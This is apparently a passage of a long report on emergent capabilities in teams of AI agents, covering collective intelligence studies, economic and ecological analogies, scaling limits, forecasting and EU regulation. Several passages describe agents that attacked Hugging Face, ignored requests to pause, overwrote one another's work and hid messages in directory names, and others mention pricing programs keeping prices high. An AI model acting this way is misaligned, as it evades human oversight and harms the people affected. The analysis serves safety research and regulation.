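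For a team of agents, the equivalent of these costs is computation. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that every message an agent writes or reads uses tokens that independent agents could use for their own attempts. Coase's reasoning predicts that designers should keep tightly linked steps inside one agent and divide work only where the agents need to exchange few messages. Kim and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since centralised teams lost most on crafting, where each step depended on the last, and gained most on financial analysis.

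Coase's argument is harder to apply to companies that use AI agents. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if agents make it cheaper to find suppliers and enforce contracts, firms may shrink and buy more from outside. The effect would be uneven because some work depends on records that are costly to move. But *The Agentic Economy* (2026) includes monitoring among the tasks that AI can automate, and managers monitor employees as well as suppliers. Whether firms shrink therefore depends on whether the cost of buying from outside falls further than the cost of managing work internally.

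### When an organisation is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, meaning that they have beliefs and goals and pursue those goals based on their beliefs. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three AI agents review a payment, which should go ahead only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived.

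| | Is the invoice genuine? | Have the goods arrived? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both conditions and still refuses to pay. List and Pettit proved that no rule, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent verdicts for every set of consistent members if it treats members alike and decides every question in the same way, using only their answers to that question.

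A group can stay consistent by voting on each of the two conditions and letting those results decide the payment. It then pays, although two of its three members would refuse. The group's position on payment therefore no longer follows from counting its members' positions on payment, and List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent with views of its own.

The argument predicts that a team of AI agents that votes separately on each part of a plan can adopt a contradictory plan. A shared record of earlier decisions, or an orchestrator that enforces them, can prevent this. However, the argument does not show that the group is more capable than its members, since one agent could apply the payment rule just as well. List and Pettit's standard is stricter than the test of prediction that Hammond and colleagues use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had vetoes and shared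 files, but they meet List and Pettit's standard poorly because they ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work.

### Are some groups better at everything?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a single statistical factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups and gave each group varied tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, followed by a harder final task. In the table, *r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

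| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
| Variation that the first factor explains | 43% | 44% |
| Variation that the second factor explains | 18% | 20% |
| Final task | Draughts against a computer | Architectural design |
| First factor and final score | *r* = 0.52 | *r* = 0.28 |
| Members' average intelligence and final score | *r* = 0.18, not significant | *r* = 0.18, not significant |

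Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (*r* = 0.26), and lower if a few people dominated the conversation (*r* = −0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (*r* = 0.23), largely because women did better on the emotion test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor.

The 43% explained by the first factor is less impressive than it sounds. The first factor would explain at least 20% of the variation even if the five tasks were unrelated. In Study 1 the average correlation between the tasks was only 0.28, which is enough for the first factor to explain about (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%, of the variation.

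Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the collective intelligence factor. The best predictor of the factor was how a group collaborated, which was about twice as important as individual skill according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Two of the five researchers had also worked on the 2010 paper.

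Critics find the evidence for a collective intelligence factor weaker. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had made little effort, which could make scores on different tasks rise and fall together. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, report that every replication by the original team and its associates succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Across 857 groups, the factor correlated with performance on separate tasks at 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40). Earlier meta-analyses had found a similar correlation, 0.28, between members' average IQ and group performance, but average IQ predicted almost nothing in the studies that measured both it and the factor.

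Results also conflict for groups that communicate in writing, as language models do. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports no general factor among groups using a text-based tool. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, from the original team, reports a factor that explains 49% of the variation in face-to-face groups and 41% in groups using text chat. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning under a general factor fit the data better than the alternatives. A modest general factor in human groups is plausible, but the evidence depends too heavily on one research network.

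Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, repeated the exercise with 108 groups of three, five or eight agents running older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. One factor explained 66.3% of the variation across five kinds of task. The best predictor was "skill congruence", the extent to which more capable agents had more links to others. Average individual ability was the next best predictor, and group size mattered little.

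A strong general factor is much less surprising in groups of these models than in groups of people, because some of the models are better than others at nearly everything. Groups built from them will differ in the same way even if interaction adds nothing. Skill congruence also has no natural value when all the agents run the same model, so its importance depends partly on how researchers score such groups. The advice to put the strongest model at the centre is sensible, but it concerns where to place a better member. Even a perfect general factor would only rank groups against one another, so researchers would still have to compare each group with a single agent to show an emergent capability.

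### Prices and scattered knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin. The price reduces many scattered facts to one number that is easy to pass on. Such a signal would suit AI agents, because sharing knowledge in words takes them a lot of computation and loses detail.

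*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers markets where AI agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect people's wants if the market is so large that no buyer has much effect on the price, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or somebody manipulates them, prices may stop combining information properly.

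Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose 1,000 agents estimate a product's value, and each agent's error has a standard deviation of $10. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 32 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, as the verdicts of the nine AI judges did, the standard deviation of the average is about $6.25, and adding more agents will hardly reduce it.

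A market of agents also needs knowledge that is worth combining. Copies of one model learned the same facts in training, so they differ only in what they learn from their users, tools and surroundings. If one agent could read all of that information, Tran and Kiela's argument would favour giving it all to that agent. Hayek's case for markets is strongest when the information is private, too much for one agent to read, or out of date by the time anyone has collected it.

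Trading agents can also acquire a joint ability that their customers don't want. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and similar evidence from German petrol stations. In a competitive market, one seller cannot do this alone because buyers would go elsewhere, so the high price depends on interaction between sellers. This fits the definition of an emergent capability better than what many teams of agents can do. However, according to research that Hadfield and Koh discuss, the programs may simply experiment too little to discover that undercutting a rival is profitable, and forcing them to explore more brings prices back down. Keeping prices high may therefore not require any skill at collusion.

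### Marks in a shared environment

Termites build mounds without central direction, each responding to changes that others have made to the structure. Biologists call this form of coordination stigmergy. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes robots that coordinate in the same way. A user specifies a structure, and the system generates simple rules that lead the robots to build it. Three climbing robots demonstrated the method using only their own sensors. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, each robot works without information about which others are working, and the loss of one does not affect the rest.

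That robustness suggests the robots have no group capability in the strict sense. If the others can carry on whenever one leaves, the last robot could presumably finish the structure alone, only more slowly. An ant bridge is different because it is made of the ants' own bodies, so a single ant could never make one.

Software agents use stigmergy when they coordinate through a shared log, database or code repository. If the comparison with animal groups holds, such teams should be able to grow without every member communicating with every other, and to survive the loss of members. The second team to prove Fermat's Last Theorem fits the first prediction, since its thousand agents coordinated largely through a database.

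*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) contrasts the simple signals and responses of animal groups with agents' use of natural language. A written note can convey a whole plan, or a mistake along with a convincing argument for it. Ants' pheromone trails evaporate when ants stop using them, so old information disappears by itself, whereas a false claim in a shared log stays there until somebody corrects or deletes it.

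### May's limit on complexity

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May studied whether a large ecosystem with random interactions would recover from a small disturbance. May assumed that each species, left to itself, returns to its normal numbers at a rate of 1. The species then influence one another through links that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Let *n* be the number of species, *C* the share of possible links that exist, and σ the typical strength of a link. A large system is almost certainly stable if

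σ√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species, 10% of the possible links and a σ of 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, so the system recovers. With 200 species and the same values of *C* and σ, it is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and small disturbances grow. Cutting the share of links to 5% brings the figure back to 0.95.

If we treat agents as species and one agent's error as the disturbance, the result suggests that a growing team should reduce the share of possible links between agents or weaken those links. It can also divide into blocks. In calculations that May drew on, communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable, but 35% were stable when all the links fell within three separate blocks of four species, with 45% of the possible links in each block. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten did better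 than one team of 100, which is consistent with this. However, they measured scores rather than recovery from errors, and ten teams also have ten chances to produce the best result.

May's assumption that influences are random poorly describes agents that conform. In the example with 100 species, each species has about ten links. If all ten pushed in the same direction with a strength of 0.3, they would add up to 3 instead of largely cancelling, and the system would be unstable. Copies of a model that tend to agree could therefore spread an error even in a system well below May's limit. Real ecosystems depart from the assumption in other ways, and coral reefs and rainforests persist despite their complexity. Designers can likewise choose links that correct errors instead of repeating them.

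Stability is not always desirable. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a group could settle on a letter only because an even split had become unstable. A team that suppressed every small disturbance would also suppress a discovery made by a single member.

### Dunbar's number and the size of groups

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others. He extrapolated this figure from other primates, where species whose neocortex, the outer part of the brain, is larger relative to the rest tend to live in larger groups.

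In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation of human group size from brain size with more data and two statistical methods. One method gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals that together ran from 4 to 520. The other gave 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. They conclude that naming any single number is "futile", and add that the trend estimates an average size, not a maximum. Other evidence for Dunbar's number comes from *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, which lists measurements of personal networks, from Christmas card lists to phone calls, that average about 154. These measurements support a typical size for personal networks, but not its derivation from brain size or a hard limit on groups.

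AI agents have no neocortex, so even a precise human figure would not carry over to them. Their limits come from how much text they can read and what communication costs. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* gives a simple model, in which a group of *N* members produces

Π = μ*N*<sup>β</sup> − λ*N*<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the members' output, and the second is the output lost to communication when every member communicates with every other. If output is proportional to size (β = 1), the best size is μ / 2λ. When communication between each pair uses up 1/150 of what one member produces, the best size is 150, and halving that loss raises it to 300. A shared record or a hierarchy can remove the need for most pairs to communicate. This may be why some teams of agents can be much larger than the critical sizes at which De Marzo and colleagues'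 groups stopped reaching unanimity.

Agents in a large population, though, may interact too little to work as a group. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed test questions on Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. Collectively, the agents did worse than individual leading models on hard reasoning problems, although this comparison is demanding because many Moltbook agents may run weaker models. They also rarely combined information from several posts and often failed even at counting in turn. The main problem seems to be that they seldom interacted. Most posts received no reply, but when agents did respond to scattered information, they often combined it correctly.

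### Swarm or tribe?

Many reports called the agents that attacked Hugging Face a swarm, and *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses the same word for agents that collaborate. In October 2026 Morris argued that "tribe" is more accurate. Members of a swarm, such as a flock of birds, respond to their neighbours without a leader or a shared script, whereas a tribe has a pool of common knowledge. In Morris's account, early humans first copied their peers, which produced norms. They then imitated people with prestige, which produced shared ideals and sacrifices for the group. Finally, they preserved the ways of the past, which produced lasting institutions. *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026) had also described the incident in terms of culture.

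The words "swarm" and "tribe" lead to different predictions. A swarm is hard to stop because it has no leader, but Morris notes that a few compromised members can misdirect it. A tribe should be better at recognising impostors, and its practices should survive when new members replace old ones.

The evidence for the three steps is uneven. Agents copied one another's mailboxes, which supports the first. For the second, Morris cites an agent that persuaded others to make a sacrifice because they had "nothing left to lose", but this does not show that any agent was imitating a prestigious one. For the third, one group of agents signed their messages, a tribe-like response to impostors. A later group did the same, but nobody has established whether they were following the earlier group's custom.

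Norms can also arise through swarm-like processes. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, a convention spread through encounters between pairs, and a small committed minority could sometimes overturn it. Even the Hugging Face group began with something like stigmergy. Morris describes an agent that noticed it could see other agents' file requests and wrote messages into directory names, where others found them.

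"Tribe" is still the better word for that group, because shared rules and assigned jobs explain much that following a neighbour does not. The word would be a poor description of agents that only vote, or of Moltbook. It also suggests lasting loyalty, and a group that existed for a few days provides little evidence of that.

### How AI agents differ from people and animals

| Difference | How it favours emergent capabilities | How it works against them |
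|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy agents | A team can gain fully trained members at once | Copies add attempts and speed, but little new knowledge |
| Copies share weights, the numbers that training sets | Members can learn the same way of communicating in one round of training | They share errors, so colleagues miss one another's mistakes |
| Agents communicate quickly | Hundreds of agents can build on one discovery | Mistakes spread just as fast, and reading messages uses computation |
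| Agents have no separate interests unless somebody supplies them | Members need no pay or contracts and may give up their own results for the team | Members have no stake of their own in challenging a colleague, and a market has no competing wants to balance |

Shared weights are probably the greatest handicap, because interaction produces a new ability only when members contribute different things. Designers can supply some of that difference by giving members separate information, tools or models. Copying and speed mainly make a group larger and faster, which can be decisive when there is a deadline, but the result is often accumulation rather than a new ability.

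The clearest advantage of multi-agent systems over human organisations is their agents' lack of separate interests. Human organisations spend heavily on contracts and supervision, and their members may try less hard in a group than alone, as psychologists concluded from Ringelmann's rope-pulling data. The advantage disappears when agents act for different people. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may be copies of the same model, but they still have to bargain, and either may gain by misleading the other.

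## Forecasting what groups of agents will be able to do

A developer who knows what ten agents can do may want to forecast what a thousand could do, what the same ten could do under a better manager, or what they could do with a new tool. Each of these forecasts is harder than the one before, because there is less past evidence to base it on.

| What changes | Evidence a forecaster needs |
|---|---|
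| The team gets more members | Results for several smaller teams, and a map of which steps must wait for others |
| The same members get a better organisation | Tests of several organisations with the same model and budget, including on unfamiliar tasks |
| Agents and tools come together for the first time | A list of the components, how reliable each is and which can use one another's output, then a trial of the combination |

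Bertalanič and Fortuna had some success predicting the effective size of teams of up to thirty agents from teams of five or fewer. Kim and colleagues' formula for choosing how to organise agents worked on familiar benchmarks but predicted success rates poorly on new ones.

### Adding members

Extra agents cannot speed up steps that must happen one after another. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967, and *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies it to agents. If a share *s* of a job is sequential and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

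1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, of which 5 are sequential. A thousand agents can do the other 95 hours of work in about six minutes, but the job still takes 5.1 hours. That is just under 20 times faster than one agent, and adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 20.

| Agents | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
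| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 100 |

The formula ignores the time agents spend communicating, so real teams do worse than it predicts. It also assumes the job stays the same size, but people with more agents often take on more work, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. If 1,000 agents spend 5% of their time on sequential steps and the rest working in parallel, they do about 950 times as much as one agent would in the same time. Amdahl's law is the better guide to how soon a team can solve one hard problem, and Gustafson's to how much routine work it can finish. Much of that routine work would count as accumulation in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

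Nobody has measured how much of the work in most jobs must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that agents can divide most economically relevant tasks, partly because they can share some context as they work. This is a judgement about ordinary paid work, and research may be harder to divide.

People can also be the sequential part. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that software companies will keep adding coding agents until human coordination becomes the bottleneck. Liang (2026) models a job as many small decisions, some of them too novel for an agent to make without human judgement. In this model, human effort can only stay constant or grow in proportion to the size of the job. Better agents reduce the human effort needed per unit of work, but the total still grows in proportion to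 the job's size.

The second team to prove Fermat's Last Theorem seems to have needed a fixed amount of human effort, since people supplied the milestones at the start and 1,000 agents then worked without anyone steering them. But Lean could check every step of the proof, and few tasks have such a checker.

### Chai's graphs of dependent steps

A single percentage doesn't show where in a job the waiting occurs. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a job as a graph in which each point is a step and each arrow leads from a step to one that depends on it. A step is ready for an agent to start only when every step it depends on is finished. In Chai's standard team, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps of its own.

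Each simulated job imitates a search for a better recipe for training an AI model, starting from a baseline recipe. Each later step tries a variant of an earlier recipe, and nearly half the steps also merge in changes from other recipes. A typical job has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps take longer in deeper layers, from 1 unit of time in the top layer to 10 in the deepest.

These settings limit how much a team can help. A typical job contains about 3,000 units of work, and its longest chain, which passes through all 17 layers, takes about 94 units. A team of any size can therefore finish the job at most a little over 30 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a job that is about 3% sequential. Many agents would also be idle towards the end, because the deepest layer has only a few steps.

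Chai scores each run by coverage, the share of steps finished, and by best score, the highest value among those steps. A recipe's value is its best parent's value plus a random change. About five in six of these changes are improvements near the start, but only about one in three is in the deepest layer. The best recipe still tends to be deep in the graph, because improvements build on one another.

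To find the best recipe, a team therefore has to follow some chain almost to the end, which takes about 84 units of time regardless of the team's size. A single agent that happened to choose the right chain would get there just as quickly. Extra agents help because they can try many chains at once, so much of their contribution resembles repeated attempts, except that the attempts share their early steps.

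Chai also considers independent attempts, each of which explores a different graph. On a scale where 1 is an excellent result, the best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, but about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores 0.95. If ten attempts had time to explore their graphs fully, at least one would find such a recipe 84% of the time. Splitting a large group into separate teams can therefore produce better results, as Wang and colleagues found with real agents.

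The simulation is a good way to work out what a given pattern of dependence implies, but the evidence for this pattern is thin. Chai fitted it to two real searches for training recipes, one for a language model and one for an image generator. The best recipe was 94% and 88% of the way down the simulated graphs, compared with 94% and 92% in the real ones. Other kinds of work may have quite different graphs. The records also show what agents chose to build on, which they may not always have needed, so the true limit on parallel work could be looser. Chai says the method gives rough estimates under suitable conditions.

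A more basic difficulty with an unfamiliar job is that nobody can draw the graph until somebody has done much of the work.

### How many agents could run

The supply of computing power is unlikely to limit the size of teams. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures don't show how many agents could be run.

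*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once, using projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need for 2025 through 2027. It converts the memory into a number of chips and multiplies by how many agents each chip could run at once. Running day and night, agents on the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time job, so this corresponds to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

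No single team will get all of that, because companies need much of the hardware for their customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Delays in building data centres could also delay the hardware.

More capacity would not necessarily make a team much more capable either. If a 4.6-fold increase took a team from 1,000 agents to 4,600, its speed-up on a job that is 5% sequential would rise from 19.6 times to 19.9 times. Using the extra capacity for a larger model, or for longer reasoning by the same agents, might achieve more.

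### A better organisation

Reorganising a large team can speed it up far more than enlarging it. If a new way of dividing the work cut the share that must be done in sequence from 5% to 1%, a team of 1,000 agents would go from 19.6 times as fast as one agent to 91 times. The same change would take a team of ten only from 6.9 times as fast to 9.2.

Forecasting is difficult because better ways of organising the agents do not exist yet. Anthropic's agents failed at Fermat's Last Theorem until they had a good shared record, and Wang and colleagues' teams did well with a forum but badly with an orchestrator. Anyone who had seen only the unsuccessful versions would have underestimated what the same agents could do. A team's score is therefore a lower limit on what its members could achieve together, much as a single agent's score depends on how good the prompt is.

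In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) treats organisation as a technology with its own rate of progress. This "parallelization technology" is whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. In Trammell's example, engineers want to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once.

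AI research has similar limits. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier computations, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement, because new agents can start with the same weights and context and read the same experiment logs. After that, progress would depend on how quickly coordination methods improve.

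Limits on how many researchers can work productively at once matter for predictions of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate. Standard growth models assume there is no such limit. Trammell replaces this assumption with a limit set by parallelization technology. If that technology keeps pace with the growing supply of research effort, the usual prediction is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

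Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies, and suggests an experiment. Increasingly large groups of agents would work for a fixed period on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would record at what group size extra agents began to duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then test how much better coordination tools changed that size. They would need to use the same model throughout.

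### Combinations nobody has tried

Forecasters cannot test every combination of agents and tools. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, which one laboratory could test in about seven months of continuous work if it spent an hour on each. The same tools form about 75 million sets of five, which would take about 8,600 years. A thousand laboratories could reduce that to less than nine years, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of all sizes, and each new tool doubles the number. The different ways of connecting agents multiply the number of combinations further. Five agents have ten possible links between them, so they can form 1,024 different networks.

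Most of these combinations would be useless, since a tool that books flights is of little use to one that analyses proteins. It is more practical to start from a task and work backwards. In the chemistry example from Hammond and colleagues, the systems for planning, prediction and synthesis may each seem harmless when tested separately, and the danger comes from combining them. A forecaster can list the stages of such a workflow and identify those that no available system performs reliably.

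A new component would help a workflow most at the stage that fails most often. Suppose a workflow has five stages that must all succeed, and existing tools complete each of the first four 95% of the time but the fifth only 5% of the time. The whole workflow succeeds about 4% of the time. A new tool that raises the fifth stage to 95% raises the workflow's success rate to about 77%, although the tool may look unremarkable. A forecaster who followed only the workflow's past success rate would have had no warning.

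Working backwards finds only combinations that somebody has thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed messages through directory names, which probably nobody would have listed as a communication tool. The list of stages also shows only that a workflow is possible. It takes a trial to find out whether the parts work together and whether the group can correct its own failures.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

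Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to general intelligence, which they think may first appear across a network of limited agents. They cite a precedent from Eric Drexler, who argued in *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

Tomašev and colleagues argue partly from economics. They expect a market with many specialists and systems that route work between them, because few customers will pay for the best model if a cheaper specialist is good enough. Standard communication protocols make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network stays sparse and general intelligence takes longer to appear. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow or physical jobs while the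 agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

A group's capabilities could grow slowly as more agents join and add skills, or suddenly when a better orchestrator makes much better use of existing agents. For example, suppose ten agents can each do a random 30 of 100 kinds of task. If tasks are assigned at random, the network completes 30% of them. But about 97 of the 100 kinds can be done by at least one agent, so an orchestrator that always chose the right one would raise the figure to about 97% without changing the agents. A forecaster could track the slow growth as a trend, but would have to test the new orchestrator to predict the jump.

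The jump depends on the agents having different skills. If all ten could do the same 30 kinds of task, an orchestrator would not help. That dependence is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because many specialist agents run the same few models and share those models' weaknesses. Access to other agents is also not enough, since agents on Moltbook seldom combined what others had posted.

Routing is also a weak kind of group capability. In the example, some member could do each task alone, so a customer who knew which agent to ask would get the same result. Tomašev and colleagues set a higher standard for a patchwork general intelligence, which should routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. They suggest measuring how complex a task the best groups can handle, how often new collaborations produce new capabilities, and whether agents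 form lasting clusters that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when such an intelligence arrives.

One of their premises in December 2025 was that most models could not manage software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. Single agents have since become much better at long tasks, which weakens that reason for dividing the work.

### Naam's case against large swarms

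Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly help by solving many problems sooner. On harder problems, the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could repeatedly make breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing such problems among themselves.

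The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports Naam's view. Under the bell-curve approximation, the best of a billion independent attempts beats the average by only three times as much as the best of ten does, though it takes a hundred million times as many attempts. This limit does not apply to agents that share their discoveries, but sharing helps only if some of the agents make discoveries.

Naam also cites data about research at OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is a reason not to treat AI activity as a measure of progress, but it is weak evidence about teams of agents. A single agent that thinks for longer also uses more tokens, experiments may have to wait for chips, and better-planned experiments could be worth more even if they are few. More data should arrive soon, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that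 OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may be a counterexample to the view that swarms add little on hard problems. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay with an introduction, notes that many people credit OpenAI's solution to a large swarm of agents. However, the solution can be credited to the swarm only if one agent with the same model and enough time would have failed, and the same number of agents working separately would also have failed.

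Naam admits that the experimental data are limited and promises to revise the conclusion as more arrive. The case is already strong for independent attempts and votes among similar agents, but much weaker for agents that build on one another's findings. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, agents with a shared log did better than several times as many agents working separately, though these were teams of five, so the result is little evidence about how a million agents would perform.

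### Stronger single models

Smith also questions whether any of this matters much when the underlying models are improving so quickly, "swarm or no swarm". If one agent can soon do whatever a team does today, the team was only a temporary way to reach that level. Kim and colleagues found that teams help less when a single agent is strong, which gives this view some support, as does GPT-6 Astra's success on the benchmark that Park and colleagues used.

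Supporters of multi-agent teams often reply by comparing agents to people. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that human societies have become exponentially more capable in the information age through coordination, and that "even generally-intelligent agents face limits when operating as individuals". The thread adds that coordination helps only if agents can find parts of the job to do in parallel. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) criticises the inference from human collective intelligence to AI superintelligence as a narrative that suits the industry. Human societies also owe much of their gain in capability to libraries, tools and schooling, and a single agent can use the written part of this without working in a team.

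Better models are an alternative to teams, but they also make better team members. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. Wang and colleagues' stronger model gained little from teamwork on easy tasks but still gained on hard ones. Some reasons for using several agents are unrelated to ability, such as a deadline or private information that its owners will not pool.

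Individual ability may also not be enough when the members of a group think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the Einsteins would have shared the same biases. Copies of today's models also have highly correlated biases, but Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. If they succeed, measurements on teams of identical copies will underestimate what later teams can do.

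Future results could distinguish these positions.

| What to measure | If groups gain new capabilities | If Naam is right | If single models make teams unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems solved by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents running the same model | The number keeps rising | Answers come sooner, but the number soon levels off | One agent with the whole budget solves nearly as many |
| The best team's lead over the best single agent, from one generation of models to the next | It lasts, or moves to harder tasks | It remains small on the hardest tasks | It shrinks on hard tasks as well as easy ones |
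| The effect of a new orchestrator on unchanged agents | The group solves tasks in several fields that no member could | The group saves time but solves few new tasks | One agent with all the tools does about as well |
| What customers buy | Lasting networks of varied specialists | More agents, mainly for faster results | One general model in place of several specialists |

The first comparison needs a generous time limit. If a test stopped after a day or two on a task as long as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, agents that only needed more time would be scored as unable to solve it.

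## Consequences for safety testing and regulation

A safety rule needs somebody who must obey it and something an inspector can test. Both are easy to find for a single AI model, because one company trained it and can test it before release. An emergent capability belongs to a group of agents, which may run different models and have different owners. Every agent can pass its own tests while the group does something nobody tested for.

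Researchers have already carried out harmful tasks by combining models that each seemed safe alone. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no leading model whose security tests covered more than the individual system. The OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also treated agents as individuals because OpenAI meant each one to work alone, but the agents formed a group.

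### Thresholds that count one model at a time

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

This threshold applies to each model separately. A thousand copies of a model take no more training than one copy. Ten different models that each took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train all fall below the threshold, although their combined training is three times the threshold. Even if those ten matched a leading model when working as a team, their training would not trigger the presumption for any of them. It is unclear how often such a team could match a leading model, since the panels of small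 models described earlier often did worse than their strongest member.

### What the EU rules require

The AI Act's definitions cover models and systems, so how the Act applies to a group of agents depends on who assembled them. The table applies those definitions to three cases.

| Group | Who answers for it | What could escape testing |
|---|---|---|
| A team that one company builds and sells | The company, as provider of one AI system | Little, if the company tests the whole team |
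| Agents from several suppliers that a business combines | The business for the combination, the suppliers for their own parts | Combinations that the suppliers did not foresee |
| Agents of unrelated owners that meet on an open network | Each owner, for its own agent | The group itself, because nobody designed or sold it |

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems for use in education or the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

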